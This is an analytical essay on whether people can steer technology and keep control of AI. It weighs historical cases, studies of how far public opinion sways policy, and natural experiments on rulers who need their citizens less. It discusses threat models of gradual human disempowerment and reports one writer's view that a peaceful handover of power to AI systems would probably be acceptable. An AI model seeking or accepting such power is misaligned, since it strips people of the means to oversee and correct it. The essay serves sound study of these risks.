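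Barnett and colleagues propose nuclear weapons as the test, and the results are mixed. Several countries built the bomb despite efforts to prevent it. But the number of warheads worldwide has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 now. American and Russian leaders made most of the cuts, partly through treaties and partly on their own initiative, after years of public protest. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

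Substitutes also explain some of this restraint. Many countries that could have built a bomb relied on an ally's instead. The two superpowers each had tens of thousands of warheads and scrapped most of them, but kept enough to destroy any enemy. The cuts are therefore better evidence that people can limit an arms race than that they can give up a decisive weapon.

Substitutes are a weaker explanation for why nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Fear of retaliation is part of the reason, but the United States lost a war in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union lost one in Afghanistan, without using nuclear weapons against opponents who had none. Luck and disobedience also played a part. On 26 September 1983, Soviet warning systems reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged this to be a false alarm and, against protocol, did not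 report it as an attack. Any human in a military system can doubt an alarm and disregard the rules, as he did. Barnett and colleagues could accept all this, since they allow that people may regulate how a technology is used. But this is a large concession, because people who could restrain the use of AI as well as they have restrained the use of nuclear weapons would have a good deal of control over it.

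Human cloning looks like a purer case of restraint. After scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, many governments outlawed the cloning of babies, and most researchers rejected it. Nobody is known to have cloned a person since. Barnett and colleagues call this an apparent counterexample but point out that cloning would take many decades to give anyone a competitive advantage. People who want children also have other ways to have them. A commenter on the LessWrong forum objected that a country could gain an immense advantage by cloning millions of copies of great mathematicians such as John von Neumann. It may be right about the advantage, but the copies would need a couple of decades to grow up, so a government that spent money on them today would mainly benefit its distant successors. The commenter argued more convincingly that if people could delay the most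 powerful AI by one generation, as they have already delayed cloning, they would have more time to learn how to develop it safely.

Renewable energy is a case of steering rather than restraint. Governments subsidised wind and solar power when fossil fuels were much cheaper, and manufacturers learned to make turbines and panels more cheaply as they produced more. Drago considers this one of the best examples in history of *differential technological development*, the deliberate effort to speed up safer technologies relative to more dangerous ones. He says that renewables now supply close to half of all electricity, but worldwide they generate about a third and make up nearly half of capacity. People also burned more coal in 2024 than in any previous year, so renewables have so far added to fossil fuels more than they have replaced them.

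In this case, people set out to make a cheap substitute. Voters and taxpayers paid for solar power before it was competitive, and then ordinary competition began to spread it. The date it became cheap matters a great deal because it affects how much carbon dioxide people emit in the meantime, even if, as Barnett and colleagues could say, solar power was bound to become cheap eventually. The method works only if the safer technology can become good enough to compete. Drago hopes that AI tools that assist workers could compete with AI systems that replace them. Barnett and colleagues think this is impossible in the long run, since a person with a better vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, while a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms.

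### Drago's charge that the thesis is unfalsifiable

Drago argues that no evidence could count against the Mechanize thesis. Its defenders can say that a technology offered no decisive advantage if a society doesn't develop it, or if a society develops it unusually early, as the United States did when it put people on the moon. If people take up an idea centuries late, defenders can say that it was always going to spread. Drago also complains that the essay first claims that technologies appear almost spontaneously once their ingredients exist, but later limits this to technologies that give a quick and overwhelming advantage.

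This charge is fair against anyone who measures a technology's advantage by whether people adopted it. But the narrower claim can be tested using estimates of the advantage made before anyone decided whether to build the technology. A historian could find out what generals and economists expected it to do, then check what happened. By this method, nuclear weapons would count as decisive, and the governments that could have built them but didn't would count against the thesis, unless an alliance gave them the same protection. Neither side has done such a study.

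Defenders of the thesis can also exclude societies that don't fit it, rather than technologies. *No True Scotland*, an essay on the history of technology, warns against this. If only societies that built in stone, kept standing armies and raised taxes through officials count as civilisations, then all civilisations will have had these things by definition. The essay recommends including cases from a wide range of societies, while accepting that recent ones may be more informative. A determinist can reply, as the economic historian Robert Heilbroner did, that capitalism exerts a steady pressure on technology which ancient China and Rome lacked. If so, the unused wheels of Mexico are weak evidence about how companies and governments will treat AI today. But the ozone treaty and the subsidies for solar power came about under capitalism, so Heilbroner's reply doesn't apply to them.

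Even someone who accepts the thesis need not conclude that choices are pointless. *Water Above the Ocean*, written by a self-described technodeterminist, points out that although water flows downhill to the ocean, much of the world's water is in lakes, clouds and glaciers. Similarly, the Amish have lived for generations without much of modern technology. The essay also considers the end of British rule in America, Canada, Australia and India. Britain was too small to govern them all forever, so in a sense they were all bound to become independent. But how they became independent mattered to the people who lived through it. Canada and Australia did so slowly and peacefully, while in India millions of people lost their homes and hundreds of thousands died.

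People can also believe that AI is inevitable and still expect it to change a great deal. The same essay argues that how a society produces things largely shapes how its rulers treat people, and it raises a concern about AI on those grounds, since governments may no longer need their citizens' work. The founders of Mechanize also expect great change. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett gave a one-in-three chance that human wages would fall below the level needed to survive within twenty years, and a two-in-three chance within a hundred. In a later exchange with Kulveit, Barnett said he objects to AI systems taking power by force, but thinks it would probably be good, or at least not bad, if people handed power to them peacefully through law and trade. That position assumes humans have some control to hand over, so he can't be cited for the view that they have none.

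Both sides have a commercial interest in the argument. All three founders of Mechanize had worked at Epoch AI, a non-profit research group that tracks AI progress. When Besiroglu announced he was leaving, one campaigner called him a traitor, Fortune reported. The founders' essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Drago thinks people who really believed full automation was inevitable would not need to recruit anyone. This is a little unfair, since the founders claim only that it will come, and more engineers could make it come sooner. Drago's own company, Workshop Labs, is developing AI models that answer to individual users, the kind of alternative his essay recommends.

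### Whether people can learn to coordinate in time

People's poor record of choosing their future may also be a poor guide to how well they can choose it later. Replying to the Mechanize essay in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit admits that humanity is not currently a very coordinated agent. But he argues that the trend is towards more deliberate choice, and that a civilisation able to act on its intentions could decide which technologies to develop. He sees a current race between people building tools for coordination and people building technology that makes human work worthless. Assadi similarly noted that a world government was impossible for most of history.

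One critic who replied to Kulveit called this trend wishful thinking. Even if it exists, the critic argued, it might take a hundred or five hundred years, and Kulveit is counting on it to solve a problem that will arrive in ten to fifty. The critic also asked what these coordination tools would be and doubted that people could adapt to them quickly enough.

The historical record partly supports each of them. The treaties on ozone and nuclear weapons all date from the last eighty years, and their closest precedents are not much older. In 1922 the great powers agreed to limit and scrap battleships, and in 1925 governments signed a ban on the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Such agreements were much rarer before the nineteenth century, as we would expect if Kulveit's trend is real. But the ozone treaty came thirteen years after the first scientific warning, and rich countries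 took almost another decade to stop making most CFCs. That was fast for diplomacy, and the problem involved few manufacturers and had a cheap solution. Rivals would have to reach an agreement on AI at least as fast, even though each expected to gain a great deal by breaking it.

Drago adds that the opportunity might shrink. Ordinary people now have money to spend, so companies have a reason to build AI tools that keep them employable. If many people lose their jobs before those tools are built, this market may disappear. Taxpayers' and consumers' money helped steer energy policy, and people whose labour nobody needs may have less of it to withhold.

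### Machine-breakers and the prediction of a passive public

Some critics of the complacent view have been criticised in turn for expecting too little of the public. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) examines two accounts of gradual catastrophe from AI, one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and one by Kulveit and his colleagues. He argues that both treat society as passive and unchanging while AI advances without interruption. In their scenarios each harm makes the next one worse, with hardly any feedback in the other direction, such as workers organising or voters turning against a technology that is hurting them.

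History makes him doubt that people would be so passive. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He sees the beginnings of something similar in hunger strikes outside AI companies and in the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, which won limits on the use of AI. He also expects conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry and those it has put out of work.

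Jedlička calls the more dramatic version of this process a *social singularity*, a point at which people's expectation of very powerful AI, rather than its arrival, provokes a reaction strong enough to change how AI develops. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to and rush to withdraw their savings. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI is about to take over might lead people to stop it, which would make the belief false.

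His argument counts against both sides. If people have repeatedly interrupted technological change, the objection is wrong about the past. And if they would also interrupt AI, the critics are too pessimistic about the future, because people would still be able to correct its course.

However, these examples are too weak to support the argument. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the looms remained in use. The Swing Riots may have slowed the spread of threshing machines in parts of southern England, but they did not stop it. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the people it was meant to overthrow. The Hollywood writers succeeded, but they did so because studios still needed them to write.

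Kulveit and his colleagues also considered revolt, but assumed that a government with AI-enhanced police and surveillance could suppress it. Jedlička thinks they said too little to justify this assumption, but he offers no evidence that it is wrong. Who is right depends on whether rulers with AI would still need people who might refuse to cooperate. The Luddites' defeat doesn't answer that question, because the soldiers who defeated them were human. Jedlička himself warns against survivorship bias. Only societies that escaped earlier technological dangers are still here to write about them, and their escape doesn't guarantee that the next danger will turn out the same way.

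### Why the cases don't give a rate

The ozone treaty is enough to refute the claim that people have never changed the course of a technology together. It is much harder to say how often they succeed. Barnett and colleagues chose the printing press and encryption because attempts to control them failed, and Drago chose solar power because an attempt to steer it worked. Either could easily add more examples, so the number of examples would reflect how hard they had looked and cannot be used to estimate the chance that people could hold back a technology picked at random.

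The historical record leaves out cases of both kinds. If people abandoned an idea early because they disliked where it might lead, they probably left little for historians to find. And nobody writes about the many changes people disliked but never tried to resist. *No True Scotland* gives an example of how much can vanish. In the second century, near present-day Peshawar, Pakistan, the Kushans built wooden towers at least 400 feet tall, higher than almost anything in Rome. Lightning eventually burned them down, and nobody is sure what they looked like.

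The record of eighty years without a nuclear war is also subject to survivorship bias. If there had been several worlds like this one in 1945, and most had since destroyed themselves in nuclear wars, historians in the surviving worlds would still find no nuclear war in their records.

Estimating a rate would require listing the cases before knowing how they turned out. This is hard for whole technologies, because there are few of them and each is different. It is easier for government policy, where researchers can collect every question pollsters asked the public over several decades and check how often the government did what most people wanted.

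## Statistical studies: how far public opinion steers governments

Martin Gilens, a political scientist at Princeton, compiled a list of this kind for the United States. He and his research assistants found 1,923 questions from 1981 to 2002 in which pollsters asked a national sample whether it favoured or opposed a specific change in federal policy. They excluded questions about constitutional amendments and Supreme Court rulings, and those with no income data or no clear outcome, which left 1,779. For each one, they searched news reports, government data and academic papers to find out whether the change took place within four years.

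Gilens and his colleague Benjamin Page concluded from this list that average Americans have almost no influence of their own on what their government does. The objection also implies that ordinary people have little control for AI to take away. If that was true of a rich democracy with regular elections, it was probably true of most other societies.

### Average citizens, the affluent and interest groups

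*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) compares the influence of average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups. The average citizen has the median income, and the affluent citizen has a higher income than 90% of Americans, about $146,000 per household in 2012 dollars. Surveys used different income brackets, so Gilens fitted a curve to the answers to each question and used it to estimate support at those two income levels. For interest groups, he took the lobbies that *Fortune* had listed as the most powerful, added ten industries that spent heavily on lobbying, and counted how many supported and opposed each policy change. He used logarithms of these counts because an eleventh ally probably matters less than a second.

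The coefficients below show roughly how much the chance of a change rises as a group moves from its strongest opposition to its strongest support.

| Group | Considered alone | All three considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The opinion of average citizens predicted policy quite well on its own, but it made little difference once Gilens and Page held constant the views of affluent citizens and interest groups. The chance of a policy change stayed at about 30% whether few or most average citizens wanted it. It rose from about 18% when one in five affluent citizens favoured the change to about 45% when four in five did. Gilens and Page infer that average citizens often get what they want, but only because richer people want it too.

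They also found a strong bias towards leaving things as they are. When 80% of the public favoured a change, it happened within four years only 43% of the time. This finding doesn't depend on separating the groups. It is evidence against the public's power to correct policy as well as to choose it, because a correction is also a change.

### Whether the data can separate the groups

Average and affluent Americans have very similar preferences, with a correlation of 0.94 between the two groups' support across the 1,779 questions, where 1 would mean that they always rose and fell together. Gilens and Page thought survey errors explained part of this, since a flattering description of a policy will raise its support among rich and poor alike. They estimated the size of such errors from sets of similar questions in the same year, and correcting for them lowered the correlation to 0.78. The figure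 of 0.03 for average citizens comes from the corrected data. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research on Policy Responsiveness*, shows that the result is very sensitive to the size of the correction, which he thinks is almost certainly too large.

Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, tried to show by simulation that the method was unreliable. He created artificial data in which average citizens had a coefficient of about 0.4, and a similar regression estimated it as near zero in more than a fifth of trials. But he had generated about 50,000 datasets and kept only the roughly 5% that resembled the real data in certain respects, which tended to be those in which average citizens appeared to have little influence. When Gilens reran the code without this filter, and without a step that converted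 each outcome to a yes or no, fewer than 1% of the datasets gave a value near zero.

Some of Bashir's simpler points are stronger. The model with all three groups explains only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, so it leaves out most of what determines policy. The list also contains at least nine questions about NAFTA, the North American trade agreement, and each counts as a separate win for the affluent.

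### The 185 disagreements

*When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) uses simple counts instead of regression. Majorities of middle-income people and the rich agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 questions, or about 90%. On the other 185, middle-income people got the outcome they wanted 87 times (47%) and the rich 98 times (53%), a difference small enough to be due to chance.

| Who favoured the change | Passed | Failed |
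|---|---|---|
| Middle for, rich against | 20 | 58 |
| Rich for, middle against | 40 | 67 |

These win rates overstate the middle's influence, because most proposals fail in Washington whoever supports them, and in these disputes the middle more often opposed change. Of the 185 proposals, 60 passed, or 32%. If neither group's opinion had mattered and 32% had passed in both rows of the table, the middle would have won about 98 times and the rich about 87, almost exactly the reverse of what happened. Bowman (2020), in *Do the Affluent Override Average Americans?*, tried 22 definitions of disagreement and also concluded that win rates are an unreliable measure of influence.

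How often proposals passed is more informative. Changes that only the rich wanted passed 37% of the time, compared with 26% for changes that only the middle wanted. Branham and colleagues conclude that the rich have an advantage but don't dominate. The poor did worse. When majorities of the poor and the middle favoured a change and the rich opposed it, it passed 20% of the time, slightly less often than changes that a majority of every group opposed.

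Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, answers that getting what you want is different from having influence. If a woman and her boss share a taxi to the airport, she may be happy with the route, but she will find out whether the driver listens to her only when she wants to go somewhere else. If much of what people get depends on more powerful people wanting the same things, they could lose it when that agreement ends, even if they keep the vote.

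### A statistical illusion in the study of disagreements

Before his work with Page, Gilens compared income groups using only the questions on which their support differed by more than ten percentage points. On the 723 such questions for the poor and the affluent, only the opinion of the affluent predicted policy. Enns argues that this result is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each of two sets of data vanishes or reverses when the sets are combined.

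Suppose we sort the 723 proposals into those the affluent liked more and those the poor liked more. Within each set, proposals with more support among the poor were more likely to pass. But the proposals the affluent liked more, which the poor liked less, passed more often overall. Combining the sets therefore links low support among the poor with a high rate of success, which cancels the upward trend within each set. For the affluent, combining the sets has the opposite effect and makes their influence look larger.

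To check this, Enns simulated a country in which the poor and the affluent had equal influence. The method put the influence of the poor at −0.01 and that of the affluent at 0.49, close to the 0.02 and 0.46 that Gilens had found in the real data. When Enns allowed for the difference between the two sets of figures, the real ones became 0.33 and 0.31. He warns against reading this as evidence of equal influence. When he simulated a country whose government ignored the poor completely, a similar adjustment still made them appear influential, because their opinions were so similar to those of the affluent. The data therefore can't show whether the government ignored the poor or listened to them.

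Enns's own solution is to treat the public as a single group. Its opinion then predicts policy about as well as interest groups' positions do. This is good evidence that policy and public opinion are correlated, but it doesn't answer Gilens's point about coincidence. The whole public's opinion correlates at 0.95 with that of the affluent, so a government that listened only to the affluent would produce much the same result.

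In an exchange published as *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns how much the political conclusion had changed. It still seemed to him that rich people rule, even if others have some say. Enns agreed that influence probably rises steeply towards the very top. But a household that Gilens counts as affluent could be two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, and his data contain almost nothing about the richest people.

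### Europe

Since 2020, studies using similar methods in the Netherlands (by Wouter Schakel), Norway (by Ruben Mathisen) and Spain (by Noam Lupu and Alejandro Tirado Castro) have also found that policy follows the opinions of the better-off more closely. The Norwegian result is surprising because incomes there are fairly equal and politicians depend much less on private donors than American ones do. Perhaps campaign money is not the main cause of unequal influence. But Enns criticizes the methods these studies share, and a faulty method could produce the same pattern in very different countries.

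Research on taxes and public spending in rich democracies gives a more favourable picture. Policy in these areas largely matches the economic interests of the middle class, and has continued to do so as pre-tax incomes have grown more unequal. The rich seem to have little influence on redistribution beyond what they gain when parties that represent them join governments. These results concern people's interests rather than their stated opinions, which may be one reason they differ from Gilens's. The poor do not consistently do well in either set of results.

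### Opinion as a thermostat

Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, who worked with Branham on the 185 disagreements, are better known for studying how opinion and policy affect each other over time. In *Degrees of Democracy* (2010), they compared government spending in the United States, Britain and Canada with polls that asked whether it was too high, too low or about right. They think the public behaves like a thermostat. When spending falls below what people want, more of them ask for an increase. If the government then raises spending, the demand fades.

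In 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, more than half of Americans told pollsters that the country spent too little on defence. Spending rose quickly under Presidents Carter and Reagan, and by 1983 fewer than a third still said so. Few of these people could have named the right defence budget, but they only had to notice whether spending was too low or too high.

A simple version of the model has one equation. Let *P* be current spending and *P\** the level the public would like. Each year spending changes by

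*c* + *g* × (*P\** − *P*)

where *g* is the share of the gap that the government closes in response to the public, and *c* is the steady pressure from everything else, such as lobbying. Suppose that the public wants 100, lobbyists push spending down by 2 a year, and the government closes a quarter of the gap each year. Spending settles where the two forces balance, at 92, because a quarter of the remaining gap of 8 is 2. The public never gets exactly what it wants, but spending can't drift far away. If *g* falls to 0.05, with the same lobbyists and the same public, spending settles at 60. A weaker public response to policy would have a similar effect, because the government would receive less of a signal to act on.

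Soroka and Wlezien found that this process worked best on prominent issues. American policy followed opinion more closely between elections than British or Canadian policy did, perhaps because a cabinet with a parliamentary majority can ignore the polls for longer. In federal countries, the public responded less clearly to changes in spending, since people find it harder to tell which government is responsible for what.

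Gilens's coefficients suggest that average Americans had little say over which proposals became law. The thermostat result suggests that they could still correct policy by pushing the budget back when it moved too far from what they wanted.

However, the thermostat findings have the same difficulty with coincidence. Opinion in different income groups tends to move in the same direction at the same time, so the figures can't show which group governments are responding to. An event such as an invasion can also alarm voters and ministers at once, and spending would then follow opinion even if ministers never looked at a poll. Budgets are also unusually easy to correct, because legislatures review them every year and can raise or lower them by any amount, which nobody could have done with the spread of farming.

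Swiss referendums provide more direct evidence than correlations do, because the vote itself decides whether a law takes effect. Citizens who collect 50,000 signatures within 100 days can force a national vote on most new federal laws, and voters have rejected about four in ten of the laws challenged this way since 1874. But rich campaigners can still influence how people vote, and the Swiss have far more power to block laws than most citizens elsewhere.

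### What the surveys leave out

Pollsters can ask only about ideas that somebody has thought of and considers worth asking about. One commenter on Gelman's exchange with Enns suspects that a policy rarely gets onto the agenda unless at least some of the richest 1% support it. If so, the public could win half of all disputes and still have little influence over what gets disputed. Gilens and Page reply that their list of policies is considerably broader than what politicians seriously discuss, but they agree that it can't show how far powerful people shape what the public wants. When politicians persuade voters to support a policy and then adopt it, a researcher will find that the policy matches public opinion, even though the politicians influenced the voters.

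The evidence also comes almost entirely from rich democracies in the last few decades. Autocrats pay some attention to public opinion to avoid revolts, but there are no surveys from medieval France, for example, to measure how much. Even a perfectly responsive American government would not give humanity control over climate change or an arms race, which depend on what many governments do.

### A range for the human baseline

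For the United States, we can roughly bound the influence of average citizens by comparing how likely a change is to pass when four in five of them favour it and when one in five do. If the coefficient of 0.03 is right, the difference is about 1 percentage point, or up to about 7 within the margin of error that Gilens and Page report. The coefficient for average citizens considered alone is 0.64, which gives an overestimate of about 23 points, since some of that influence must belong to richer people who wanted the same things. A cruder comparison gives 16 points, because proposals that majorities of the poor, the middle and the rich all favoured passed 40% of the time, while those that all three opposed passed 24% of the time.

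Of every hundred policy changes that most people strongly want, probably about 5 to 15 happen because average citizens want them. The public's power to correct policy is harder to quantify, but it appears to be greater than this on prominent issues over several years.

Defenders of the objection are therefore right that even citizens of a democracy seldom choose what their government does. But to show that these citizens have almost nothing to lose, defenders need an estimate of public influence close to zero, and such an estimate depends on a disputed correction for survey errors. They also need to explain why citizens couldn't lose the benefits they now get by coincidence, which are probably larger than those they get through their own influence.

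## Natural experiments: what happens when rulers need their people less

Citizens often get what they want from governments that give little weight to their opinions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest this is because governments need people to work, pay taxes, fight and carry out orders, so they have their own reasons to keep most people healthy, educated and fairly content. If that need is why the interests of rulers and citizens coincide, AI systems that did the same jobs could make those interests diverge, even if everybody kept the vote.

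The first answer to the objection depends on this claim. We can test it, at least roughly, because some rulers have needed their people much more than others. A railway or an oil field can change how many soldiers or taxpayers a government needs, for reasons that have little to do with how it wants to treat them. Researchers call such an event a *natural experiment* because it changes one condition much as an experimenter would, though never as cleanly.

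### Explicit and implicit alignment

Kulveit and colleagues use the word "alignment" for whole societies as well as for AI systems. An economy or a state is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems aligned in two ways, by acting on them deliberately and by being necessary to them.
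3. If the systems come to rely less on human work and thought, both kinds of influence will weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. For example, a company that grows rich without workers can spend its money on lobbying.
6. If enough of these systems fail together, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, perhaps for good.

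*Explicit alignment* is deliberate influence, such as voting, striking or boycotting a brand. *Implicit alignment* comes from people being needed, and is much the same as feedback through participation. A woman who buys coffee every morning isn't trying to steer the economy, but shops cater to her because she has money. She earns that money because somebody will pay for her work. Kulveit and colleagues point out that consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and that workers have received about 60% of its income for over a century.

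They suspect that the implicit kind matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it. An election has a date and a result, but nobody records the orders a ruler never gave because he expected his officials to refuse, or which clinics a government built only because its factories needed workers. Even a totalitarian government has needed people to staff its secret police. It could not treat those people, or the part of the population they came from, too badly, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else did.

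### The threat of revolt and the right to vote

In the nineteenth century, rich men in several European countries gave the vote to poorer men who were likely to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the rich did this to avoid a revolution. A government that fears a revolt could give the poor money instead, but the poor are dangerous only occasionally, when they happen to be organised, and they know that the payments will stop once the danger has passed. The vote is a more believable promise because it lets them set taxes in quiet years too.

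Suppose, for illustration, that the elite can afford to give the poor 10 a year, and that a revolution would be worth 6 a year to the poor, since the fighting would destroy much of what they seized. If the elite pay only when the poor could revolt, and that happens in just one year out of ten, future payments will average about 1 a year, so the poor do better to revolt when they get the chance. Giving them the vote prevents this, because they can then take 10 every year. But if the poor can revolt in nine years out of ten, the payments will average about 9 a year without any vote, and the elite can keep the peace without giving up power.

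The model therefore implies, oddly, that people who can threaten their rulers nearly all the time are less likely to get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may be why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party of the period, introduced a welfare state. In 2018, Paul Castañeda Dower and three colleagues found some evidence for the implication in Russia. When the tsar set up elected local assemblies in 1864, peasants received fewer seats in districts where they had rebelled more often.

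The Swing Riots, in which English farm labourers broke threshing machines, provide a more direct test. They peaked between the British general elections of 1830 and 1831, and the second was in effect a referendum on reforming Parliament. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. Each extra riot nearby raised the share of a constituency's seats that reformers won by 0.47 percentage points, allowing for how the constituency had voted before. The share was about 5 points higher in constituencies with at least twelve riots nearby than in those with one or none.

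Aidt and Franck checked whether the riots had broken out in places that were already turning towards reform. The riots began near Sevenoaks in Kent and spread along the main roads as labourers saw or heard what others were doing, so a constituency's walking distance from Sevenoaks predicts how many riots it had. That distance is unlikely to have affected the constituency's politics in other ways, once they allowed for its links with London. Estimates of the riots' effect based on this distance were larger than the original ones. The riots also did not predict the result of the 1830 election, which took place before most of them, as we would expect if they caused the later swing.

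Aidt and Franck credit the riots with about half of the reformers' gains. Their figures imply a little less, since the reformers' share of seats rose 13.7 points, from 42.9% to 56.6%, and the riots account for 5.2 of those points. Aidt, Leon and colleagues, in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, report that credible threats of revolution also led to reform elsewhere in Europe and in Africa. But voters may have been easier to frighten than politicians. Aidt and Franck (2019), in *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?*, found that urban unrest had some influence on how members of Parliament voted on the reform bill in March 1831, but rural riots had none. Peaceful campaigning also mattered.

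The Reform Act of 1832 did very little for the rioters themselves. It raised the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, and farm labourers had to wait until 1884 for the vote. The government that passed it had already hanged 19 of the rioters and transported almost 500 to Australia.

Cox, Fresh and Saiegh (2023), in *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform*, doubt that the Act was a concession. English landowners had long opposed a professional police force because they feared that the king would control it. The reforms of the 1830s removed this objection by giving taxpayers' representatives control of government spending, and towns soon set up police forces. In 81 towns that did so in 1836, policing accounted for 23% of the next year's budget. On this account, the reformers shared power with the middle class, whose money they needed, and used the money to control the labourers.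 That still supports the idea that rulers make concessions to people they depend on. But the harvest also depended on the labourers, and they got policing rather than concessions.

Neither account shows what happens to people who already have the vote when their rulers stop fearing them. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can take the vote away once the poor have it, because doing so would be hard after political parties have formed. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make it easier.

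### Mass armies

The number of soldiers governments need has depended heavily on technology. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) compares the wartime armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Before railways, an army had to find much of its food on the land it crossed, so an army of millions would quickly have starved. Armies were about 2 million men larger on average after 1859, when France first made significant use of trains in a war. The share of the population under arms, which had averaged less than 2% in the three previous centuries, rose by about 2 percentage points. After 1970, as guided missiles made huge armies less useful, the share fell back to roughly its old level.

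For about a century, governments needed more ordinary men to fight than ever before, and many of these men gained political rights. In 1914, about two in five British men couldn't vote. In 1918, Parliament gave the vote to nearly all of them and to most women over thirty.

The effect on taxes is easier to measure. In countries that raised mass armies for the First World War, the top rate of income tax rose from 4% in 1913 to 63% in 1920, according to *Taxation as Compensation* in the New Rambler Review. In comparable countries that did not, it rose from 10% to 17%. In *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, the political scientists Scheve and Stasavage found the same pattern in inheritance taxes between 1816 and 2000, and little evidence that extending the vote had raised these taxes. Their earlier article, *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010), reports that in peacetime neither universal suffrage nor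 left-wing government was associated with taxes becoming much more progressive.

If Scheve and Stasavage are right, implicit alignment did more than explicit alignment to make the rich pay. But they think these taxes came from a sense of fairness rather than from soldiers threatening not to fight. In their account, most people came to see it as unfair that some men risked their lives while others stayed at home and made money, and saw taxing the rich as a way to even this out. EuropeNow's review of their book, *Taxing the Rich*, explains that this argument faded along with memories of the wars. The distinction may not matter much for AI, since a government with an army of machines would face neither a mutiny nor an argument about sacrifice.

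Countries at war also desperately needed money, and comparing whole countries can't fully separate the effect of that need from the effect of conscription. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, studied up to 18 countries and found that mass warfare raised taxes on the rich only where the rich lacked the economic resources to prevent it.

Rulers who need people can also try to change what those people want. Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017) presents a theory of this by Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni. In their theory, when governments began to conscript mass armies, they took less from their populations and provided more public services so that people would be willing to fight. They also promoted a common national identity for the same reason. Kulveit and colleagues treat mass schooling as a benefit that people got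 from being needed, and cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan in support. But in her own research, governments often expanded primary schools after rebellions to teach children to obey.

The end of mass armies is a natural experiment too. If people owed their rights mainly to their usefulness as soldiers, those rights should have shrunk after 1970. Top tax rates did fall in many countries. But Portugal, Greece and Spain became democracies in the 1970s, much of Latin America followed in the 1980s, and most of eastern Europe after 1989. No established Western democracy took the vote away from the men it no longer conscripted. However, these governments still needed people as workers and taxpayers, so their example can't show what would happen if governments didn't need people at all.

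### Oil and the rentier state

A government with enough oil doesn't need many taxpayers. Political scientists call a country a *rentier state* if its government gets much of its income from abroad, typically by selling oil, and few of its people help produce that income. Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states as their main example of what could happen if governments lived off taxes on AI companies.

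In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Ross examined 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those dependent on oil exports were considerably more authoritarian, both in the Middle East and outside it. Other mineral exports had a similar effect, but crop exports did not. That difference supports the idea that rulers' dependence on their people matters, because farming employs many more people and most of the money goes to private owners instead of the state.

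Ross considers several ways oil might have this effect. A government that doesn't tax people may face fewer demands for a say in how it spends money. It can buy support with jobs and subsidies and pay for more police. The country may also grow rich without the changes in education and work that often lead to democracy. Ross found at least limited support for each. He acknowledges a weakness in the tax argument, which comes from the history of England and France, where kings who wanted money had to bargain with parliaments. John Waterbury, a specialist on the Middle East, replied that heavy taxes in that region had often caused revolts but had not turned into pressure for democracy.

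Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the whole finding in 2011. Saudi Arabia was not a democracy before it found oil, so comparing it with Denmark shows little about what oil did. They instead followed individual countries over time, some from the nineteenth century, to test whether each became less democratic as its oil income grew. They found no such tendency, and in some tests oil appeared to help democracy slightly. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, also found no robust long-run effect of oil income on three different measures of democracy and freedom.

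Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross answered in 2014 that foreign companies had kept most of the profits from oil until governments nationalised the industry in the 1970s. In the years after about 1980, they found, oil did seem to make a move to democracy less likely. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, likewise suggest that the effect may exist only in certain periods or places. They note that the United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources and stayed democratic, and that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela.

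The evidence is weaker than Kulveit and colleagues imply when they present rentier states as an established example. Oil probably helps some dictators stay in power, but there is little sign that it destroys working democracies. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and it still is. Someone who expects people to keep their rights under AI could reasonably point to Norway, although its government still taxes its citizens heavily and needs them for nearly everything else.

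The Gulf monarchies raise a different problem because being needed by the economy doesn't guarantee good treatment there. In Qatar, foreigners make up almost nine in ten residents and do most of the work. They have few rights, and for many years most of them could not leave the country without their employer's permission. Qatari citizens contribute much less to the economy, yet they receive free health care and well-paid government jobs. However, they can't vote their rulers out, and their comfort depends on the ruling family's continued goodwill.

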